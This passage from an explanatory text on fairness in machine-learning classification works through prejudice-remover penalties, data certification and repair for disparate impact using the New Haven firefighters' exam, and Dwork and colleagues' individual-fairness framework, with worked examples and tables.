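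The table also compares the prejudice remover with Calders and Verwer's two-naive-Bayes method. This method fits one naive Bayes model to men and another to women, then repeatedly adjusts the prior odds of a high income for one sex until the two models predict high incomes for equal shares of men and women. At each step, it raises women's odds if the models predict fewer high incomes than the data contain, and otherwise lowers men's. This keeps the total number of predicted high incomes close to the number in the data, which the prejudice remover has no mechanism for doing.

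The rival method beat the prejudice remover, with its weight set to 15, on both accuracy and parity, and Kamishima and colleagues conceded that the rival removed prejudice more efficiently. But they argued that it was crude, because a lender using it would raise the scores of everyone in the disadvantaged group alike, whatever their ability to repay. They argued that their own penalty makes the model rely less on features that depend on the group and more on features that don't.

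### What the learned weights do

They illustrated this with artificial data on 20,000 people, divided at random between group 0 and group 1. Each person has a random number $\varepsilon$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Feature $a$ is $\varepsilon$, and feature $b$ is $\varepsilon + 1$ in group 1 and $\varepsilon - 1$ in group 0. A person belongs to the positive class if $a + b$ is at least zero, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.5 in group 0 but only −0.5 in group 1. The base rates are therefore 31 per cent in group 0 and 69 per cent in group 1.

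The published weights make it possible to check what the model learned. With a penalty weight of 150, the total for a person in group 0 is

$$55.3\,\varepsilon - 53.0\,(\varepsilon - 1) - 53.6 = 2.3\,\varepsilon - 0.6,$$

and for a person in group 1 it is

$$56.1\,\varepsilon - 54.1\,(\varepsilon + 1) + 53.6 = 2.0\,\varepsilon - 0.5.$$

The model selects anyone whose total is at least zero.

| Penalty weight | Group | Weights on $a$, $b$ and constant | Cut-off on $\varepsilon$ | Share selected |
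|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.3, 11.3, −0.03 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 0 | 1 | 11.3, 11.4, 0.06 | −0.50 | 69% |
| 150 | 0 | 55.3, −53.0, −53.6 | 0.26 | 40% |
| 150 | 1 | 56.1, −54.1, 53.6 | 0.25 | 40% |

The model still relies heavily on $b$, the feature that depends on the group, with a weight of 53 in size against 55 for $a$. It cancels the shift between the groups with constants of −53.6 and 53.6, which leaves a nearly identical cut-off on $\varepsilon$ for everyone. Kamishima and colleagues noted that the weight on $b$ had become smaller in size than the weight on $a$, and concluded that the model was trying to ignore $b$, but the two weights are too close to support that conclusion.

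The model's error rates are 9 per cent in group 0 and 29 per cent in group 1. Their sum meets Zhao and Gordon's lower bound, so the model is about as accurate as parity allows. It is also fair to individuals if $\varepsilon$ is the right similarity metric, since two people with the same $\varepsilon$ now get the same decision in either group. If the metric is a person's true class, the model treats equals unequally, because it refuses the people in group 1 whose $\varepsilon$ lies between −0.5 and 0.25 and accepts others of the same class.

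The weights also show a problem with the training. Weights of 2.3 on $a$, zero on $b$ and a constant of −0.6 would give everyone in group 0 exactly the same probability as before, while reducing the small-weights term to a tiny fraction of its size. The optimiser therefore stopped well short of the best solution, which would have ignored $b$. The paper warns in general terms that the penalty makes the objective bumpy, with many local minima, which are points where every small change makes the objective worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. On the artificial data, results became unstable at penalty weights above 200.

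A more basic problem is that the method fits separate weights for each group, so a man and a woman with identical features can get different probabilities. The classifier therefore fails the test of the imaginary twin, and its users must know each person's sex when they make a decision. In the paper's terms, this is direct prejudice. The method removes indirect prejudice partly by introducing direct prejudice, as the Employment Service did with its separate tables.

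### Average probabilities and final decisions

The penalty calculates selection rates by averaging probabilities, but a lender usually approves everyone whose probability is above one half. A penalty of zero therefore doesn't guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose every woman has a 30 per cent chance of being classed as high-income, while half the men have a 55 per cent chance and the other half 5 per cent. Both averages are 30 per cent, so the penalty is zero, but a cut-off at one half selects half the men and no women.

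In *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017) suspected that the two-naive-Bayes method had done so well because it counts final decisions, so they rewrote their own penalty to do the same. The new penalty jumps whenever a person crosses the cut-off, so they had to train the model with a slower search that doesn't need gradients. They also tried a much simpler method, training ordinary logistic regression for each sex and then shifting each group's cut-off until the selection rates matched.

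They reran the methods on 15,696 records from the Adult dataset. The impact ratios below are calculated from their other figures, again assuming that women make up a third of the records.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap | Share of everyone selected | Impact ratio (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.862 | 0.172 | 18.5% | 0.29 |
| Original penalty | 0.814 | 0.056 | 5.0% | 0.18 |
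| Penalty on final decisions | 0.828 | 0.008 | 24.1% | 0.97 |
| Two-naive-Bayes | 0.825 | 0.000 | 23.4% | 1.00 |
| Separate cut-offs | 0.840 | 0.000 | 16.9% | 1.00 |

Counting final decisions fixes most of the original penalty's problems. The original put everybody in one class at any weight above 100, whereas the new version still worked at 10,000. The new version did less well on a Dutch census of 60,420 people, where it reached a gap of 0.001 but its accuracy fell from 0.819 to 0.716. The original penalty kept an accuracy of 0.790 there but only narrowed the gap from 0.171 to 0.161. Separate cut-offs were more accurate than the new penalty on both data sets, with 0.778 on the Dutch one, and closed the gap at least as fully. That fits the later proof by Xian and colleagues that adjusting good scores after training is the most accurate way to reach parity. The penalty also has no advantage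 in treating individuals alike, since its separate weights do the same thing as separate cut-offs, only less visibly.

Lower accuracy may not be a loss if the records reflect past discrimination, because a classifier that disagrees with them may be right. The 2017 paper tests this on artificial data with two sets of labels, fair ones that don't depend on the group and unfair ones that do. The classifiers were trained only on the unfair labels. Ordinary logistic regression matched 98 per cent of the unfair labels and 89 per cent of the fair ones. The two-naive-Bayes method matched 91 and 93 per cent, and the original penalty 93 and 92. Aiming at parity brought predictions closer to the fair labels, but the data were constructed so that those labels satisfied parity. Nobody knows how far this is true of the census data.

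### Later penalties

Most people who use the prejudice remover now get it from AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness methods, where the default penalty weight is 1. Since a weight of 5 closed only a quarter of the gap in the 2012 experiment, the default probably does very little on data like these. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) could not tell from the toolkit's documentation which definition of fairness the method is meant to achieve. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) trained the toolkit's version on data they had corrupted by deleting some minority records and changing favourable labels to unfavourable ones. On a set of criminal records, its results were so erratic that some fell outside the plots, and it did poorly even on statistical parity.

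Researchers have since changed nearly every part of the penalty. Sakuma, one of the four researchers who introduced it, later worked with Fukuchi on whether low dependence in training carries over to new people. In *Fairness-Aware Learning with Restriction of Universal Dependency using f-Divergences*, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2015) point out that existing methods did not guarantee this. They use f-divergences, a broad family of measures of how far apart two distributions are.

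*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a penalty that compares the groups' whole distributions of probabilities rather than their averages. This deals with the example of the 55 and 5 per cent chances, because groups with identical distributions have equal selection rates at any cut-off. The penalty treats the two distributions roughly as arrows and grows with the angle between them. On Adult, a neural network with no penalty had an accuracy of 85.6 per cent and a gap between men and women of 16.5 percentage points. The prejudice remover cut the gap to 0.7 points at an accuracy of 81.8 per cent, and the new penalty cut it to 2.4 points at 83.3 per cent.

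The prejudice remover achieved better parity than the new penalty. But Liu and colleagues also measured how often each classifier correctly identified people with high incomes. Without a penalty, the rates for high-earning men and women differed by 8.4 percentage points. The prejudice remover widened that difference to 12.5 points, and the new penalty cut it by about 70 per cent. If similarity is defined by actual income, this difference matters more than the last point or two of parity.

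The original method handles one protected attribute at a time, so it can miss unfairness to a combination of groups, such as the blue men in Kearns and colleagues' example. To address this, *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) measures the mutual information between the decision and all the protected attributes jointly. On Adult, with 20 groups defined by sex and race, the strongest reported penalty reduced the index from 0.0283 to 0.0045, while accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.788. *MIFair* also handles more than two outcomes. In predicting hair colour from photographs, it reduced the index by 96 per cent and accuracy by at most 9.1 per cent.

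Small groups are still a problem, because each batch of training data must contain enough of their members to estimate a selection rate. The penalty also still averages probabilities, so the earlier mismatch with final decisions remains. Monnier and colleagues set the threshold for acceptable fairness at a gap of 0.2, which they describe as common practice. The raw census data would meet that threshold, with a gap of 0.19 between men and women.

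*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty further inside the model. A neural network turns each person's record into a list of internal numbers before it makes a prediction. During training, the method splits these numbers into a part that should carry no information about the protected attribute and a part that should absorb it. The model uses only the first part to make its prediction. The method needs people's sex for training but not for later decisions, so it has no separate weights for men and women.

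On Adult, the gap was 19.4 points with no penalty, 3.6 with the prejudice remover and 1.0 with FairSplit. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks high earners above everyone else, was 76.7, 74.5 and 72.9, respectively. The separation is incomplete because a sufficiently flexible program can still predict a person's sex from the supposedly neutral part. Redesigning the penalty also cannot remove the error that comes from the difference in base rates, which is 19.8 points in this version of the data. Under Zhao and Gordon's bound, if the remaining gap is 1.0, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 18.8 points.

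## The New Haven firefighters' exam and the certification of data

The 1991 ban on adjusting test scores by race left open whether an employer could throw out a whole test because its results differed by race. New Haven, Connecticut, did that in 2004, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Computer scientists later used the exam results to test a method of checking data for disparate impact before anyone builds a classifier from them.

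### The exam that the city threw out

In late 2003, 118 New Haven firefighters took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. A written exam counted for 60 per cent of the score and an oral exam for 40 per cent, and candidates needed a combined 70 per cent to pass.

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
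| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Across both exams, 60 per cent of white candidates passed, compared with 30 per cent of black and Hispanic candidates, an impact ratio of 0.50. The difference was larger among the top scorers. The city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. With eight lieutenant and seven captain posts open, 19 people were eligible for immediate promotion, of whom 17 were white and two were Hispanic.

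Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. Frank Ricci, who is dyslexic, told the city's civil service board that he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day and had paid a neighbour to read the materials onto tape. The board split two to two, so it did not certify the results. Ricci, 16 other white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, sued the city.

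The city replied that it had acted to avoid liability for disparate impact. The trial court sided with the city, noting that everyone had taken the same test and nobody had been promoted. The court had a point under the formal definitions, since a rule that promotes nobody satisfies both statistical parity and individual fairness, as does a lottery that gives everyone the same chance.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2009 by five votes to four. The majority held that discarding the results because the higher scorers were white was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A low impact ratio is not enough, because an employer may keep a job-related test unless it refuses an equally valid alternative with less impact.

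The majority found no strong evidence that the exams failed on either count. The firm that wrote them had interviewed officers and ridden along with them, deliberately including extra minority firefighters in this research. A different weighting of the written and oral parts would have let the city consider three black candidates for the open posts, but nobody had shown that it was equally valid. Rounding scores to whole numbers and treating equal scores as ties would have made four black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. But adopting that method after seeing the results, to raise minority scores, would have broken the 1991 ban. The majority reasoned that if an employer can't rescore a test by race, it certainly can't discard the test to get a better racial balance.

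The Court did allow employers to consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. An employer who waits for the results can do much less, so checking the data beforehand would be useful.

### Predicting the group from the data

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed such a check. It requires the data but not the employer's algorithm, which may be secret. The checker tries to predict each person's group from the other features. If nobody can do this well, no classifier that uses only those features can select the groups very unequally, because its decisions could then be used to predict each person's group.

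They measure the predictor by its balanced error rate, the unweighted average of its error rates on the two groups. Guessing gives 0.5, whatever the groups' sizes. With an ordinary error rate, a program could score well by putting everyone in the larger group, just as calling everyone low-income is 76 per cent accurate on the Adult data.

To derive the threshold, take a classifier that selects a share $\beta$ of the minority and a share $s$ of the majority. Turn it into a predictor of group by guessing "majority" for everyone it selects and "minority" for everyone it rejects. This predictor is wrong about the minority members who were selected and the majority members who were rejected, so its balanced error rate is

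$$\text{BER} = \frac{\beta + (1 - s)}{2}.$$

If the classifier's impact ratio $\beta/s$ is 0.8 or less, then $s$ is at least $1.25\beta$. Putting that into the formula gives

$$\text{BER} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \beta - 1.25\beta}{2} \;=\; \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}.$$

So any classifier that selects a share $\beta$ of the minority and has a ratio of 0.8 or less can predict group membership with an error no higher than this threshold. If even the best predictor of group membership has a higher error, no such classifier exists, and the checker can certify the data.

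For the firefighters, $\beta$ is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.4625. Guessing that everyone who passed was white and everyone who failed was black or Hispanic gives a balanced error rate of 0.35. This is well below the threshold, so the exam data fail the check.

In practice, Feldman and colleagues search for the best predictor with a support vector machine, a standard algorithm that looks for a boundary between two classes, adjusted so that both groups count equally. If the predictor's error is above the threshold, they certify the data. But the proof requires the best possible predictor, and a weak algorithm may miss a pattern that a stronger one would find. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, point out that someone who wants the data to pass has an incentive to test them with a weak predictor.

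### Why a certified data set can still fail the four-fifths rule

A more serious problem would remain even with a perfect predictor. The formula for the balanced error rate contains only the difference between the two selection rates, so it can be rewritten as

$$s - \beta = 1 - 2\,\text{BER}.$$

McNamara and colleagues proved that the lowest balanced error rate any predictor can achieve therefore determines the largest gap any classifier can produce. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) expresses the same limit as the total variation distance between the groups, which is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that fall in any one set of records. But the four-fifths rule concerns a ratio, which can be low even when the gap is tiny.

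Take data whose best predictor has an error of 0.49. At $\beta = 0.3$ they pass, because 0.49 is above 0.4625. But an employer could still use them to select 1 per cent of the minority and 2 per cent of the majority, an impact ratio of 0.5. Used as a predictor of group, that employer's rule has a balanced error rate of

$$\frac{0.01 + 0.98}{2} = 0.495,$$

which is worse than the best predictor, so the check gives no warning of it.

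The certificate covers only classifiers that select enough of the minority. If the largest possible gap is $g$ and a classifier selects a share $a$ of the minority, it can select at most a share $a + g$ of the majority. The ratio of the minority's selection rate to the majority's is therefore at least $a/(a+g)$, which is guaranteed to reach four-fifths only if $a$ is at least $4g$.

| Lowest balanced error of any predictor | Largest possible gap | Minority selection rate needed to guarantee a ratio of 0.8 |
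|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 40% |
| 0.4625 | 0.075 | 30% |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 8% |
| 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.8% |

Feldman and colleagues noted that their bound becomes uninformative as $\beta$ approaches zero, and suggested using the lowest plausible value when $\beta$ is uncertain. But they estimate $\beta$ from one set of past decisions and intend the certificate to cover any decision later made from the data. An employer can satisfy the check by setting a lenient pass mark and then select only the top few candidates. In New Haven, 30 per cent of the black and Hispanic candidates passed, but only 4 per cent were eligible for immediate promotion.

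Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, showed that no limit on the balanced error alone can guarantee a ratio. Their own counterexample is a classifier that selects nobody, which is awkward because its ratio is zero divided by zero, but the classifier that selects 1 and 2 per cent makes the same point. They replace the plain average with a weighted one. For a ratio of 0.8, errors on the minority get a weight of 5/9 and errors on the majority 4/9, and a classifier meets the four-fifths rule exactly when

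$$\tfrac{5}{9}\,\beta + \tfrac{4}{9}\,(1 - s) \;\ge\; \tfrac{4}{9}.$$

The threshold no longer depends on $\beta$. The classifier that selects 1 and 2 per cent has a weighted error of 0.441, which is below 4/9, so a perfect search would find it. But rejecting everyone gives exactly 4/9, or about 0.444, and a difference of 0.003 is easy to miss in a sample of a few hundred people.

Menon and Williamson tried this on the German credit data, which covers 1,000 people labeled as good or bad credit risks. They trained models of varying quality to predict whether a person was over 25. Every model was on the same side of the weighted threshold as of the 0.8 ratio, which had to happen because the two conditions are algebraically equivalent. The result doesn't show that any of the models was the worst classifier the data allow.

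McNamara and colleagues found another limit that does control the ratio. It depends on the kind of record most strongly associated with the majority. If the groups are equal in size, no kind of record may have more than a 5/9 chance of coming from the majority. This is very strict, because a single rare entry on a CV, such as membership of a men's rugby club, would make the data fail the test, since an employer could hire only the people who have it.

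### Repair by rank

Feldman and colleagues propose a way to repair data that fail the check. They find each person's rank within their own group, then replace the person's score with the score at the same rank in a distribution halfway between those of the groups. This is similar to the Employment Service's use of percentiles, but it produces a score in points and applies to every numerical feature.

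They illustrate it with invented scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. The women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and the men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The halfway distribution has an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get

$$475 + 2 \times 75 = 625.$$

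A woman with 500 is half a standard deviation below the women's average, and gets $475 - 0.5 \times 75 = 437.5$.

| Person | Original score | Half repaired | Fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 500 | 562.5 | 625 |
| Woman | 750 | 687.5 | 625 |
| Woman | 500 | 468.75 | 437.5 |

After full repair, men and women have the same distribution of scores, so any cut-off selects them at the same rate. The order within each sex stays the same, so a college can still choose its strongest men and strongest women. The halfway distribution also minimises the total earthmover distance to the two groups' original distributions, where earthmover distance is the smallest average change in scores needed to turn one distribution into another. In the example, men and women start about 150 points apart by this measure, and the repair changes scores in each group by about 75 points on average.

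After the repair, the man and the woman who both scored 500 are 187.5 points apart. If the similarity metric is the original score, the repair violates individual fairness for almost any cut-off between 437.5 and 625. If the metric is instead rank within one's own group, there is no conflict, as in the loan example.

The groups used for ranking don't have to be the protected ones. Feldman and colleagues compare their method to a Texas law that admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas. The law uses students' rank within their school, and the school a student attends correlates with race, but no official needs to know anyone's race.

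An employer who repaired the firefighters' scores by race would have no such defence. If the number of passes stayed at 56, parity would require about 32 white candidates and 24 black and Hispanic candidates to pass, so nine white candidates who had passed would fail. The Supreme Court treated race-based rescoring as so clearly unlawful that it used the ban to argue against discarding the test. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that *Ricci* creates a circularity, in which a remedy for disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment. The check for predictability avoids this problem because it doesn't change anyone's score.

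### Partial repair

Full repair can make predictions less accurate, so Feldman and colleagues also allow partial repair. The simpler version moves each score a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to its fully repaired value, as in the half-repaired column of the table, and keeps the order within each group. The other version moves people by steps in rank, and can change the order of two people in the same group. They conjectured, but did not prove, that this version becomes steadily fairer with more repair.

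Moving scores closer together does not necessarily make the group harder to predict. Suppose every man scored 400 and every woman 550. Half repair would give the men 437.5 and the women 512.5, and the score would still predict everyone's sex perfectly.

del Barrio and colleagues proposed random repair to deal with this. Each person's record is fully repaired with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise left alone. At $\lambda = 0.5$, half the people in the example get the same repaired score of 475, whatever their sex, and the largest possible gap falls from 1 to 0.5. In general it falls to $1 - \lambda$ times its original size. As *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) notes, partial repair by distance offers no such tight control. But random repair has an obvious cost to individuals, since two women with identical records can get different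 scores because of a coin toss.

### When features are repaired one at a time

Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately. Group membership can therefore remain perfectly predictable from a combination of features, even when each feature alone carries no information about it.

Suppose half the candidates in both group A and group B do well on a written exam, and half do well on an oral exam. Each exam has the same results in both groups, so neither exam needs repair on its own. But suppose the same people in A do well on both exams, while everyone in B who does well on one does badly on the other. Anyone can then tell the groups apart by comparing a candidate's two marks. An employer who requires good marks on both exams will select half of A and nobody from B.

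Milder differences in correlation can also produce unequal selection rates. Suppose marks on both exams follow the same bell curve in each group, but the correlation between the two marks is 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. An employer who selects everyone whose average mark is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean will take 5.7 per cent of A and 2.6 per cent of B, a ratio of 0.46.

del Barrio and colleagues extended the repair to all the features jointly. They move both groups to their Wasserstein barycentre, the same kind of middle distribution that Xian and colleagues used for adjusting scores, but here over whole records. If the joint distributions match exactly, then so does every correlation, and any classifier trained on the repaired records satisfies parity.

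Joint repair is harder to compute. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares current methods by training logistic regression on the data they repair. Most of them improve the impact ratio. Methods that work directly with the sample tend to improve fairness more but lose accuracy, while methods based on neural networks tend to keep accuracy but leave some of the gap. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) describes a theoretical limit on the lost accuracy, proved by Gordaliza and colleagues. Under full repair, the best classifier loses at most a constant times a measure of how far the groups are from the barycentre.

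### What happened on three data sets

Feldman and colleagues tested certification and repair on the firefighters' data, the German credit data and the Adult census records. According to R Documentation's *Ricci*, the firefighters' data include each candidate's race, the post they wanted, and their written, oral and combined scores. In the German data, the protected attribute was age, divided at 25, where earlier researchers had found the largest difference in outcomes. Feldman and colleagues compared each original data set with 20 repaired versions, ten for each type of partial repair.

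In the certification test, almost every data set with a predictor error above the threshold also had an impact ratio above 0.8. The few exceptions were very close to the line, and Feldman and colleagues attributed them to errors in estimating $\beta$. The result is encouraging but covers only the classifiers they tried. They had set these to give good and bad outcomes equal weight, so probably none of them selected just 1 or 2 per cent of people, and the experiment was unlikely to expose the threshold's weakness.

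They define utility as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the outcome, and use it to measure how much predictive accuracy is lost through repair. Random guessing gives a utility of 50 per cent.

| Data | People | Groups compared | Utility before repair | Utility after full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Men and women | about 74% | about 72% |
| German credit | 1,000 | Over 25 and younger | about 72% | about 50% |

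All three data sets failed the four-fifths rule before repair, and repair could bring each above it. On Adult, this reduced the classifier's predictive performance very little. On the German data, full repair left the classifier no better than chance at predicting who was a good credit risk. Some partly repaired versions went past parity and favoured the minority.

The German result is surprising because the repair preserves the order within each age group, so it should leave a good deal of information about who will repay. Feldman and colleagues suspected that the labels in the data were the cause, and noted that rival methods also lost accuracy there. Ties may also have contributed, because the researchers converted ordered categories to whole numbers, and a person's rank is fairly arbitrary when many others have the same value. A lender couldn't know from the proof alone whether repair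 would lower accuracy by two percentage points or twenty-two.

The New Haven results are the hardest to interpret. The researchers held back about 39 of the 118 candidates, a third, for testing, so one more candidate passing could noticeably change a group's pass rate. They also had no record of who became a good officer, so they treated the city's original pass list as correct. Every departure from the disputed exam's results therefore counts as a loss of utility, even if the exam result was wrong.

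On the Adult and German data, they could reach any given level of fairness with higher accuracy than three rival methods, including Kamishima and colleagues' prejudice remover. Some of this advantage came from how they set up their classifiers, since their logistic regression was much fairer and more accurate than the rival study's version even before any repair. They also repaired the Adult data for race and sex together, which reduced accuracy by about as much as the more damaging of the two separate repairs. But they averaged the impact ratios of white women, non-white men and non-white women, which can hide a low ratio for one of these groups.

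The AIF360 toolkit still offers the method under the name Disparate Impact Remover. Defrance and colleagues found that its documentation has the same gap as the prejudice remover's and also doesn't explain how the method works.

### Later certificates and what they cover

Since then, researchers have tried to certify data without assuming that their predictor is the best one. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) argue that a useful certificate must hold for the sample someone has, for any later classifier, and without assumptions about the shape of the data. Earlier methods usually trained a neural network to predict the group and treated its failure as a sign that the data were fair, although other work had shown that this often makes data look fairer than they are.

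Jovanović and colleagues solve this by simplifying the data until the best predictor is easy to find. A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their features, puts each person into one of a limited number of cells. Later users see only the cell. Suppose three cells hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of group A, and 40, 35 and 25 per cent of group B. The most unequal classifier accepts only the first cell, so no classifier can have a gap in acceptance rates above 10 percentage points. The real shares are uncertain, so they use confidence intervals to raise the limit until it holds with high probability.

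This certificate covers every classifier that uses the cells, including one built by someone who wants to discriminate, provided that new applicants come from the same population. It still limits the difference between the groups' selection rates, whereas the four-fifths rule limits their ratio, so a limit of 10 points guarantees the rule only for classifiers that select at least 40 per cent of the group with the lower rate. People in the same cell always get the same chance of selection, but one of the tree's questions can put two nearly identical people in different cells.

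Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the user choose the limit in advance, such as a gap of at most 5 points with 95 per cent confidence. Their program transforms the data, trains an opponent to predict the group from the transformed data, and tests it on people outside its training data. If the upper confidence limit on the gap is too high, the program returns "No Solution Found". In their experiments, six rival methods either broke the chosen limit at least a tenth of the time or predicted less well. But the guarantee again assumes the best possible opponent, and in practice the opponent is only well trained.

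A certificate also does not show whether the data are still useful. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) gives the extreme case, in which the data receive a perfect certificate after everyone's record is replaced with random numbers.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a single finished model instead of a data set. It builds a confidence interval for each group's disparity and issues a certificate if the intervals include zero, so the certificate means only that the auditor did not detect a difference. A small sample makes this certificate easier to obtain, because wide intervals are more likely to include zero. Under the limits of Jovanović and of Luo, a small sample makes certification harder, because the uncertainty counts against the data.

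None of these guarantees protects similar individuals, but McNamara and colleagues offer a limited one that does. Suppose a decision rule is individually fair on the original data, and a repair moves all but a share $\delta$ of people by at most a distance $\epsilon$. If someone applies the same rule to the repaired data, at most a share $2\delta$ of randomly chosen pairs will get chances that differ by more than their original distance plus $2\epsilon$.

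In the SAT example, full repair changes the scores of about 98 per cent of people by 125 points or less. The theorem then covers at least 95 per cent of pairs, but it allows two people with the same original score to be treated as if their scores were 250 points apart.

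## The loan advertisement and the proof of when similar treatment gives parity

Feldman and colleagues' repair aims at parity while trying to change people's scores as little as possible. Three years earlier, Dwork and colleagues had instead required that similar people be treated similarly, let decision-makers pursue their own interests within that requirement, and worked out when parity would follow.

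The loan advertisement example was motivated by a case that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2010. A tracking network collected data on people's browsing, shopping and location, and sorted each person into one of 66 market segments. One of these, "White Picket Fences", had a median household income just over $50,000. Capital One, a credit card company, used the segments to choose which card to show a first-time visitor to its website. The worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding minorities towards worse credit offers.

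### The similarity condition as an optimisation problem

Dwork and colleagues separate the party that holds the data (here the network) from the party that wants people classified (the card company), and they trust only the first. The company states what it would lose by each possible decision about each person. Write $L(x, \text{yes})$ for its loss from offering person $x$ the good card and $L(x, \text{no})$ for its loss from not offering it. The network then looks for the probabilities $p(x)$ that make the total expected loss as small as possible:

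$$\min_p \; \sum_x \Big[\, p(x)\,L(x,\text{yes}) + (1-p(x))\,L(x,\text{no}) \,\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad |p(x) - p(y)| \le d(x,y) \;\text{ for every pair.}$$

This is a linear program, meaning that the unknowns appear only in weighted sums, and standard software solves it efficiently. With 1,000 people, there are 1,000 unknowns and 499,500 pairs to check.

A small example shows how the condition affects a lender. Group B has two applicants, with a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance of repaying, and group A has two, with a 0.5 and a 0.9 chance. The distance between two applicants is the difference between their chances of repaying. The bank gains $100 if a borrower repays and loses $180 if the borrower defaults, so it expects to make $72 on the applicant with a 0.9 chance and to lose money on each of the other three.

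Without the condition, the bank lends only to the applicant who scores 0.9. That violates the condition, because the applicant who scores 0.6 is only 0.3 away but has no chance of a loan. The linear program gives the four applicants, from the lowest score to the highest, chances of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The bank then turns away its one profitable applicant half the time, and its expected profit falls from $72 to $29.60. Raising the top applicant's chance would force the bank to raise everyone else's too, and it would lose more on them than it gained on the top applicant.

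The company can't undo the protection afterwards if it acts on the segment alone, because two people with nearly the same chance of being placed in each segment also have nearly the same chance of any action that follows. But the program sets probabilities only for the people on its list, so a newcomer needs some further rule.

Limiting the difference between two people's chances works only if the metric places similar people very close to 0 apart and very different people close to 1 apart. Dwork and colleagues suggest that limiting the ratio instead may be better in this respect, because distances can then go well above 1. At a distance of 0.05, one person's chance of either outcome could be at most about 1.05 times the other's. This version generalises differential privacy, a standard for databases under which any published answer must be almost as likely with one person's record as without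 it.

### Three ways to satisfy parity and still wrong people

Dwork and colleagues give three examples of why requiring parity is not enough. In each, parity holds but individuals are still treated badly. The opening section mentioned two of them. In "reduced utility", an employer who knows only the majority's culture recruits equal shares from both groups but picks the less talented members of the minority. In the "self-fulfilling prophecy", a bank deliberately lends to the minority applicants who will default.

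In the remaining example, "subset targeting", an advertiser shows an advertisement to half of each group, which satisfies parity exactly. In one group it picks the half who are likely to want the product, and in the other the half who almost certainly don't. Nearly all the clicks come from the first group. An employer could use this trick to fill its applicant pool with men while showing that equal shares of men and women saw the vacancy.

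Parity for a group also doesn't protect a smaller group inside it. Suppose an advertiser must reach people with HIV at the same rate as everyone else, say 20 per cent, and a fifth of people with HIV have AIDS. The advertiser can meet that rate by showing its message to everyone with AIDS and nobody else with HIV.

The similarity condition prevents these abuses only if the metric measures the right thing. A metric based on ability to repay prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy, because creditworthy applicants in both groups must then have the same chance of being selected. A metric based on interest in the product prevents subset targeting. Reduced utility is harder to prevent, because the metric has to place a talented minority engineer close to a talented majority financier. Whoever designs it needs to know about both cultures, and this knowledge is the "awareness" in the paper's title.

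### The largest gap that similar treatment allows

The paper's main theorem uses the earthmover distance, mentioned earlier with the repair of SAT scores, to measure how far apart two groups are under the similarity metric. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, describe the groups' distributions as two mounds of sand. The earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one mound into the other, where the work of moving sand is the amount moved times the distance it travels.

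The theorem says that if no two people are more than 1 apart, then

$$\max_{p \text{ individually fair}} |s_A - s_B| \;=\; d_{\text{EM}}(A,B).$$

In words, the largest parity gap that any individually fair classifier can show is exactly the earthmover distance between the groups.

For the four applicants, the smallest average move from group B's scores to group A's is 0.2, achieved by moving 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.9. (Moving 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.5 would average 0.3.) So no individually fair lender can have a gap above 0.2. A lender that uses the score as the acceptance probability reaches this limit, with average probabilities of 0.5 for group B and 0.7 for group A. The profit-maximising lender also reaches it, with averages of 0.1 and 0.3. Its impact ratio is only 0.33, so limiting the gap again does not prevent a low ratio.

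Half of the proof is short. The plan pairs up members of the two groups, and the similarity condition applies to each pair:

$$p(0.5) - p(0.4) \le 0.1, \qquad p(0.9) - p(0.6) \le 0.3.$$

Averaging the two lines gives $s_A - s_B \le 0.2$. The same argument works for any groups and any plan, and the plan with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit.

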